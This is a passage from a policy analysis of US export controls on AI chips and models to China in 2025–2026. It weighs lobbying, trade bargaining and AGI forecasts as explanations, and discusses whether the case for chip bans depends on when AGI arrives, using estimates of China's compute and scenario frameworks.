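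In July 2025 the administration reversed its position on the H20, and Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China. Chinese regulators then questioned whether the H20 contained hidden means of access and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the April restriction began.

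In December 2025 Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security turned this into a rule in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions:

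- exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers;
- shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50 per cent of the quantity shipped to American customers for use at home;
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips;
- chips that enter the United States before going on to China pay a 25 per cent tariff.

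The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which had put the legality of the 15 per cent deal in doubt. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so sending it to an American laboratory for testing makes it an import, on which the government may charge a tariff. The volume cap still allows large sales to China. If American customers receive a million of these chips, China can receive 500,000, or a third of the combined total.

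| Chip | Processing performance | Multiple of the 2023 limit of 4,800 | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 0.5 | Licence required since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 3.3 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 × 16 = 20,912 | 4.4 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 7.5 | Not allowed |

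By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's leading family of chips, Rubin, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. In November, Trump suggested to Fox News that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. This is close to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan abandoned in 2022 in favour of the largest possible lead. Biden's officials objected to a sliding scale, and their objection still applies, because a Chinese company could match the processing performance of 10,000 B200s with about 23,000 H200s, though it would need more electricity and wiring.

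### How many chips arrived

Very few H200s reached mainland China in 2026, and Beijing was a large part of the reason. US licensing records show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none had shipped by then. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July, even though more buyers had licences.

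The first official deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. The Chinese government was also approving imports case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). The US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

By November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, according to the Reuters report in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the previous quarter. She said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason.

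These figures are hard to reconcile. If an H200 costs about $25,000, then $2.4 billion buys at most 96,000, about a ninth of the number the Commerce Department had approved by May. The 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion, so most of them can't have been part of that quarter's sales. Probably tens of thousands of H200s had entered the mainland with American permission by late 2026.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, blamed weak demand, citing a "paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That doesn't fit well with the 600,000 chips waiting at the border. Chinese companies apparently wanted them, but their government wanted those companies to buy from Chinese makers. This is a problem for the plan to keep China dependent on American technology, which needs Beijing's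 cooperation. It also supports what defenders of the 2022 controls had told the Treasury, that Xi was already trying to replace American chips and the dependence would not last.

### Opponents in the cabinet and Congress

Several of Trump's officials opposed selling better chips to China. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick had persuaded Trump not to discuss Blackwell sales with Xi at their meeting in South Korea. A year later Lutnick had switched sides. Bessent said publicly that he was frustrated by the delays of Lutnick's Commerce Department in restricting certain Nvidia chips, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the next rule themselves.

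In 2025, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, proposed adding the Gain AI Act to the annual defence bill. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Nvidia led a lobbying effort against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the final bill. At a hearing a year later, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million fighting the proposal.

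Opposition then grew in both parties. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act. The original version would have made the Commerce Department notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip licences, so that Congress had time to block them by passing a resolution, as Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains. By December the bill had changed a good deal. These were the main chip bills at that point:

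| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to such chips | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track exported AI chips, by location or inventory checks | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Restrict more chipmaking equipment, after a period of talks with allies | Cleared for the defence bill |
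| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department license remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House, not law |

On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the first three to the defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for half a century. The terms were also still changing. Lau and colleagues describe a November draft of the AI Overwatch Act that permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips, while Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months.

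Support for these bills doesn't depend on a view of AGI. The Gain AI Act was about who gets scarce chips first, and the Chip Security Act is about smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backed all three measures in the defence bill, summarised them as measures to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to tag every exported chip. Members of Congress may privately worry about AGI, but they built a large majority on other grounds.

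### "Super intelligence" and the November 2026 rule

In 2026 Trump's officials began calling AI "super intelligence". After Trump met Xi in Washington in September, the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence" and to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors. The accord did not cover chip sales to China.

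The new word is poor evidence that officials had come to expect superintelligence in the usual sense. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced its next chip rule on 15 November, it used the phrase "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" for the same AI chips it had been restricting since 2022.

The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million across one data centre or several linked ones, equivalent to about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,824). Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the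 recipient belongs to an American company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights.

The administration had rejected the AI Diffusion rule as too burdensome, but its own restrictions were now stricter in one respect. The old rule's licence exemption for small orders allowed more than twice as much computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The law firm also doubts that the bureau has the legal authority to regulate rented computing power. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

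An official who feared self-improving AI could have written this rule, since a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one, but the details suggest a broader purpose. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so an official worried only about such training could have set the threshold many times higher and caused less trouble for data centres in Southeast Asia. The rule exempts systems that only rank or suggest products and content, but not any system that generates new content. The officials who wrote it were therefore concerned with what modern AI can do, but the reason they gave was circumvention of the existing restrictions.

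The timing suggests that a scandal prompted the new rule. On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship with Huang. Beijing denied trying to spy on him. Megaspeed already faced allegations that it had helped China obtain restricted chips. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the new rule followed within days. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day, after Trump and Vance pressed its directors.

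Talk of self-improvement did affect a bill that would regulate American laboratories rather than chip sales to China. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, was revising the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would make developers disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it.

The dialogue with Beijing did not replace the restrictions either. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He said this had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyber attacks. That argument is based on hacking, which AI can already do, so it doesn't depend on a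 forecast of AGI.

### The controls on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on an American AI model, and fear of hacking again mattered more than fear of AGI. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse and had gone on public sale three days earlier. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular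 frontier model.

The immediate cause was an Amazon researcher's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyber attacks. Amazon's chief executive passed it on, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a frantic few days inside the administration after officials received it. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

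China was part of the stated justification. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says the letter warned of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that one of the regulations Lutnick relied on applies only where there is such a risk. He would therefore have had to cite the risk whatever his main motive was. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) says that a separate report of a group linked to China gaining access to Mythos rests on a single source, and that, according to Anthropic, officials never raised the matter.

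The order's scope is also evidence that China was not the main reason for it, since an official worried about China would have had little reason to cut off Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and that Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had been relaxed and that it was restoring Fable 5 worldwide. The administration's motives are harder to judge because its relations with Anthropic had already broken down over military uses of Claude.

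### Lobbying, rare earths or belief?

At least two explanations for the loosening have nothing to do with AGI. One is Nvidia's influence. Huang lobbied for months before the H200 decision and had built a close relationship with Trump. The company had also lobbied Biden's officials, with much less success. But Nvidia asked for permission to sell Blackwell chips to China and never got it. So Huang's influence helps explain why Trump went as far as allowing H200 sales, but Nvidia did not set the policy.

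The other explanation is that the administration lifted the restriction on H20 sales in exchange for magnets. In April 2025 China began to require licences for exports of several rare earths, which are used in magnets for cars, missiles and many other products, and some foreign factories soon ran short. When the administration allowed H20 sales again in July, Lutnick told Reuters that the decision was part of the agreement on magnets. This is unusually direct evidence, because Lutnick was the cabinet member responsible for the restriction.

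Trade negotiations are a weaker explanation for the decision to allow H200 chip sales to China. Trump announced it in December 2025, about five weeks after he met Xi, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out. Governments do not usually bargain for something and then refuse it, though Beijing may have wanted the option to buy, or a small supply for its best companies.

China still had this leverage in November 2026. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, and the wider trade truce ran only until 10 January 2027, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Just before his trip to Shenzhen, Trump told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there", but his administration published the remote-access rule that same week. Rare earths may have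 kept the new measures milder than some officials wanted, but didn't prevent them.

The evidence that doubts about AGI caused the policy changes is less direct. Sacks and Krishnan published their doubts in August 2025, after the H20 reversal, so they may have been describing views they already held or defending a decision already made. When Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended H200 sales in January 2026, he said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". That was almost exactly how the advisers had described their alternative aim, but he didn't mention how far away AGI was.

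The sequence of decisions is the best reason to doubt a simple link between officials' views on AGI and the restrictions. Trump's officials restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, allowed its sale again in July, approved the H200 in December and closed the remote-access gap in November 2026. There is no sign that their expectations about AGI shifted each time. An unchanged view can't explain why policy moved between strict and lenient, but trade talks, lobbying and a spy scandal can.

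A steady view of AGI could still affect how strict the policy is on average. In 2023 Biden's White House refused to let Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, which scores 4,992. Trump approved one that scores 15,824. Both presidents withheld the best chips available at the time and kept the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Officials who doubted that AGI was near still believed that computing power is militarily useful, which was enough to preserve much of the 2022 policy. But their doubt probably made the size of the American lead seem less important, and so made it easier to trade some of that lead for magnets, tariff revenue or Nvidia's goodwill.

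The timing of Blackwell chip sales to China may provide a clearer test. If Trump follows the schedule he gave Fox News, China could buy the chips in late 2028 or 2029. Buchanan expects AGI-like systems by January 2029, and an official who shared that forecast would have a strong reason not to allow sales then.

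## Does the case for chip restrictions depend on when AGI arrives?

A ban on chip sales puts a rival behind in compute within a year or two, because its companies can't buy the newest chips and others can. It also gives the rival's own chipmakers a market with little foreign competition, and after many years they may supply everything the rival needs. The ban therefore helps the country that imposed it if AGI arrives while the rival is still short of chips, but it may have made the rival stronger if AGI arrives after the rival's industry has matured.

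This argument holds only if compute affects who builds the most capable AI and the ban reduces the rival's supply despite smuggling. The ban must also speed up the rival's chip industry, and that industry must eventually supply more chips than the rival could have bought without the ban.

Nathan Labenz made a version of the argument to Jake Sullivan in a 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution. He thought the restrictions would hold China back in important ways over the period covered by the shortest AGI forecasts. He was less sure about what would happen if AGI hadn't arrived by 2030, because he had seen China build a hospital in about eight days and didn't want to bet against it building a chip industry in five years. Sullivan didn't argue about dates, because he thought the chips mattered to national security either way.

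### Opposite forecasts, opposite policies

In a January 2025 essay, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the restrictions on the grounds that very powerful AI would probably arrive soon. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just released a model close to the best American ones, and many commentators concluded that the restrictions had failed. Amodei replied that the model's lower cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in training costs. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might use it to build better AI and make their lead last.

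On this view, it hardly matters how good Chinese chip factories are in 2032, because the decisive years come before then. Anthropic would also gain from the policy Amodei recommends, since it competes with Chinese companies for customers and with every other developer for a limited supply of chips. In the essay he set aside whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his, but his argument depends on a forecast from a company that raises money on the expectation of very powerful AI.

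Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepts that a chip blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been a few years away and only the United States had the chips to reach it. However, it says that AI progress from scaling has stalled and that the leading models are becoming hard to tell apart. For example, GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, is similarly good at coding and relies entirely on Chinese chips. In that case, strict controls mainly shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and leave it to Chinese firms.

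The claim about a wall looks weak, since Cunningham and colleagues found later in 2026 that capability had kept rising with training compute along a steady curve. The conclusion might still hold, because superintelligence could be decades away, but it also depends on how quickly Chinese chips can replace American ones. GLM-5 is evidence that Chinese chips can support a good model, but not that China can make enough of them to supply the whole country.

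### An example with invented figures

Suppose a ban leaves the rival with 10 per cent as much compute as the United States in year 3 and 60 per cent as much in year 10, when its own chip factories are running well. Without a ban, it buys American chips and has 50 per cent as much in both years.

Without the ban, the United States has twice the rival's compute in both year 3 and year 10. With the ban, it has ten times as much in year 3 but only 1.7 times as much in year 10. The ban therefore helps a great deal if the threshold comes in year 3 and does slight harm if it comes in year 10.

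If there is no threshold, compute in every year counts. If the rival's share under the ban rises in a straight line, it averages 35 per cent between years 3 and 10, compared with 50 per cent without a ban, and passes 50 per cent at about year 8.6. If it then stays at 60 per cent after year 10, the excess over 50 per cent takes until about year 20 to cancel out the earlier shortfall. So the ban can reduce the rival's total compute for a long time even if AGI never comes. But without a race to win, the government has less reason to ignore two decades of lost chip sales.

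Officials don't know the date, so suppose they give the threshold a probability p of coming in year 3, and otherwise expect it in year 10. If the rival's share in year 10 under the ban is Y per cent, the ban lowers the rival's expected share at the threshold when:

10p + Y(1 − p) < 50

| Rival's share in year 10 with the ban (invented) | Threshold in year 3 | Threshold in year 10 | Chance of the early date needed to justify the ban |
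|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Ban helps (10% against 50%) | Ban helps (30% against 50%) | None |
| 60% | Ban helps (10% against 50%) | Ban hurts (60% against 50%) | More than 20% |
| 90% | Ban helps (10% against 50%) | Ban hurts (90% against 50%) | More than 50% |

If the rival's share under the ban is 60 per cent in year 10, a chance of just over one in five that AGI arrives at the early date is enough to justify the ban, because the ban cuts the rival's share by 40 points at the early date and raises it by only 10 at the late one. If the share is 90 per cent, officials would have to think the early date more likely than not. If it is 30 per cent, the ban helps at both dates, so the case for it no longer depends on which is more likely. Officials therefore need a forecast of how the rival's factories will develop at least as much as a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

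A government that sells chips now and plans to stop when AGI looks close may not avoid the problem, because the chips it has already sold keep working. If American compute doubles every year and a rival's stock stops growing when it is half the size of America's, the rival takes about 2.3 years to fall to 10 per cent of the American level (log 5 ÷ log 2). In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the restrictions in Biden's National Security Council, says he expects a lag of a few years between stopping exports and seeing the effect. By contrast, an American cloud company could cut off a Chinese customer at once if it knew who the customer was.

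### Banning chips and banning the machines that make them

The rival reaches 60 per cent in year 10 only if it has the machines to make advanced chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted both the chips and the machines, and the two restrictions affect the rival's compute at different times.

| Policy | Rival's compute in the next few years | Rival's compute after about ten years |
|---|---|---|
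| Ban chips, sell machines | Falls sharply | Probably recovers, since domestic chipmakers have both customers and tools |
| Sell chips, ban machines | Changes little | Still depends on imports |
| Ban both | Falls sharply | Depends on whether the rival can build the machines itself |

The timing argument is strongest against a policy of banning chips while selling chipmaking equipment. The United States has not followed that policy. Khan and Flynn's 2020 plan was to ban the equipment and sell chips to most buyers. McGuire calls the equipment restrictions the foundation of US policy. He says five companies make the vast majority of advanced equipment: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

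Labenz's hospital is a poor guide for the same reason. China can build a hospital quickly from materials it already makes, but no one in China yet makes an equivalent of ASML's most advanced lithography machines. According to Epoch AI, that probably won't change until after 2030. Until then SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines and print the finest patterns in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips.

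Huawei's history suggests that manufacturing, rather than design, is the main obstacle. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei designed the world's most powerful AI chip, on paper, and TSMC made it. The 2020 rule then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and by his account the company made no more AI chips until 2024.

### How many AI chips can China make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million. To compare different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the processing performance of Nvidia's H100 counts as 0.5. Huawei's output is 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei will produce about 3.8 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

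The biggest bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 shows how Huawei gets around the shortage:

| Huawei chip | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | A slower type, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
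| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips need foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

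Past forecasts of Huawei's chip output have been too low. The Commerce Department said the company could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed a generous 800,000, double the highest public estimate, and that now looks about right. Even on that assumption, the chips Huawei made in 2025 had only about 5 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. That figure would fall to 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

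McGuire concludes that the restrictions hurt China more over time, because each new frontier model needs more chips than the last. This is the opposite of the timing argument, and the estimates to 2028 support him. For Huawei's output to rise from 1 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 to 60 per cent in 2032, ten years after the October 2022 controls, that percentage would have to multiply by about 2.8 every year (60^(1/4) ≈ 2.8). If Nvidia doubled its output every year, Huawei would have to multiply its own by about 5.6 every year.

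These estimates don't directly measure the shares in the example, because other Chinese companies also make AI chips and Nvidia sells to the whole world. They are least useful after 2030, when China may have better lithography machines. Huawei also plans to release its first AI chip with vertically stacked layers of circuits in 2030, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. The company has shown that it can beat its own schedule. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei moved its next training chip forward by nine months, while admitting that supply can't keep up with demand.

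### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers have much more compute than Chinese factories could supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made one estimate from indictments and press reports about chips that left legal channels, and another from the number of dealers in China and how much they sold. Known allegations, many unproven, add up to nearly 300,000. The rest depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected.

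Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. An October 2026 forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, puts China's compute from all sources at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade report. Rented foreign chips make up 1 million of the 2026 total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total. About 65 per cent of the 2027 total comes from chips designed in the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower total of about 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The Institute for Progress published its forecast before the November 2026 rule on remote access. If that rule ended all foreign rental, the 2027 total would fall to 6 million.

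The Institute for Progress also estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's compute for training AI. China therefore has about 6 per cent of the American level four years after the ban began, not far from the invented 10 per cent in year 3. But American companies would probably have spent more on data centres than Chinese companies even without restrictions, so the ban can't explain the whole gap.

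The other invented figure, the 50 per cent the rival would have without a ban, is much harder to test. The Commerce Department had licensed nearly 880,000 American chips by May 2026, which gives some idea of how much difference sales could make. If most were H200s, each worth about one H100-equivalent, they would have roughly matched Huawei's output for the year.

National totals may also be the wrong measure. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China only needs to gather enough compute in one laboratory to match the leading American ones, even if its national total is smaller. It says China already has enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which it puts at about 100,000 chips. That is a small part of a stock of several million. However, a laboratory's experiments can take far more compute than its final training run, and the largest runs are growing.

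The Institute for Progress finds that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind the best American ones despite the 16-fold gap in compute, and attributes this partly to distillation. An official who supports the ban because of AGI should therefore consider how much a lead of that length would matter, as well as how much compute the ban denies China.

### Would China have built its own chip industry anyway?

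If China would have developed its chip industry just as fast without the ban, the ban doesn't have the later drawback that the timing argument assumes. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) says Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a top national priority and spent heavily on them before anyone in Washington contemplated the restrictions. The Institute for Progress says Beijing will probably use purchasing rules to guarantee demand for domestic chips whatever Washington does. It expects American sales to add to China's compute without replacing domestic production.

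Sullivan is right about Beijing's intentions, but Chinese companies preferred Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware. As long as companies could buy Nvidia chips, Huawei struggled to win the customers who would pay for its next design and write software for its chips.

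That has changed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* says Chinese officials pushed companies towards domestic chips after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Eric Xu, a Huawei executive, said Chinese chips are less powerful but buyers can count on getting them. He has an interest in saying so, but the orders suggest his customers agree.

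The restrictions probably sped up the growth of China's chip industry, though Beijing already wanted to develop it. Lifting them wouldn't necessarily slow that growth, because Beijing itself now limits imports of American chips.

### Reasons that apply at any date

McGuire says officials in 2021 and 2022 disagreed about whether AI would keep improving with more compute. Some were certain it would, while he thought it was a strong possibility but not guaranteed. He says they all expected the restrictions to be worthwhile "no matter what". He names uses of AI that would matter long before AGI, including military logistics, battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons and hacking.

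This is a good reason not to sell chips to a rival, but a weaker reason to think a ban will hold back the rival's armed forces. A government that controls its companies can send the available chips to the army first. If China's military took 5 per cent of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents, it would have 230,000, which is plenty for planning supply lines. A national shortage is more of a constraint on work that can use almost any amount of compute, such as searching millions of programs for security flaws.

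Compute also matters for running models every day, whether or not AI has crossed any particular threshold. More chips allow more copies of a model to run and let each copy work longer on a problem. Labenz told Sullivan that supporters of the restrictions had shifted their goal from denying China military applications to denying it frontier models, and then to ensuring that America could run more AI workers. He worried that ordinary Chinese people would conclude that the United States was trying to deny them AI doctors. Sullivan said this was neither the aim nor, in his view, the likely result.

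The gap in processing performance may overstate the American advantage in running models. To write each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the Nvidia chip does about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the two are equal in memory speed per dollar. However, Huawei can't get enough fast memory to make many of these chips. So restrictions on memory and the machines that make it may do more to limit how widely China can use AI than restrictions on processors alone.

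### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government, tried to make such assumptions explicit in their January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Kritik Bakis reprinted. They ask three questions about the future, and the possible answers combine into the eight worlds below. They advise the United States on what to do in each world, but don't discuss chip restrictions in all of them.

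| World | Superintelligence? | Easy to copy? | China racing? | Advice most relevant to technology restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Tighten export controls as far as the government can enforce them |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Protect compute, model weights and talent; share access with allies selectively |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Use chip controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
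| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Use a short lead to strengthen defences or to block others |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Keep controls to slow China, without obstructing sales elsewhere |
| 6 | No | No | No | Keep critical parts of the AI industry at home and offer partners access |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Expect less from controls, which may even hinder the spread of American AI |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | Make American and allied systems the global default |

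In Sullivan and Feldman's framework, the case for chip restrictions depends at least as much on how easily China can catch up as on whether superintelligence arrives. They support export controls in World 5, where superintelligence never arrives, but doubt their value in parts of World 3, where it does. China is racing in both worlds, but it can catch up more easily in World 3. Brookings nonetheless uses their essay to argue that chip policy depends largely on whether superintelligence is imminent.

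The framework separates worlds with superintelligence from worlds without it, but it doesn't account for when superintelligence arrives. Arrival in 2028 would call for different restrictions from arrival in 2045. Copying can also become easier as Chinese factories improve. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that the United States influences how easy copying is, because tighter export controls can make catching up harder.

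Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. Officials should then prepare for the most dangerous worlds, especially World 1, even if they seem unlikely. Intelligence agencies should watch for signs that the odds have changed, such as faster progress at the frontier or quicker imitation, and the government should have a plan ready for each world. Across most of the worlds, they recommend investing in compute, energy, research, manufacturing and skilled people, managing AI's risks, and working with allies.

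They also want officials to identify which policies they could reverse if the forecast changed. Chip policy is hard to reverse in either direction. A government can lift a ban in a day, but the rival keeps the factories it built in the meantime. If the government allows sales and later stops them, the rival still has the chips it already bought.

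## Would the first country to build AGI keep a lasting advantage?

Officials who restrict China's access to chips because AGI may be near assume that the first country to build it would gain an advantage its rivals couldn't soon match. Some critics doubt that anyone could tell when AGI had arrived. Others think power goes to the countries that use a technology best, whoever invented it, and many point out that Chinese laboratories have usually matched American models within months. These objections make a lasting advantage from AGI alone look unlikely. They are weaker against the fear of self-improving AI, and weaker still against worries about hacking, where a lead of a few months can already be useful.

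### Would anyone know when AGI had arrived?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, that AGI would not bring a sudden change in what AI can do or how it affects the world. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could tell that the Manhattan Project had succeeded when the bomb exploded, and the weapon had an immediate effect on the war. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be hard to recognise and slow to have any effect.

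They find a fault in every kind of AGI definition. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which depends on the economy as well as the system's abilities. For example, whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, so nobody could confirm that a system met the definition until years after its release. Other definitions require a system to truly understand cause and effect, which is hard to test from outside. Definitions based on exam scores are easy to check, but a developer can train a model to pass the exams without making it much more useful.

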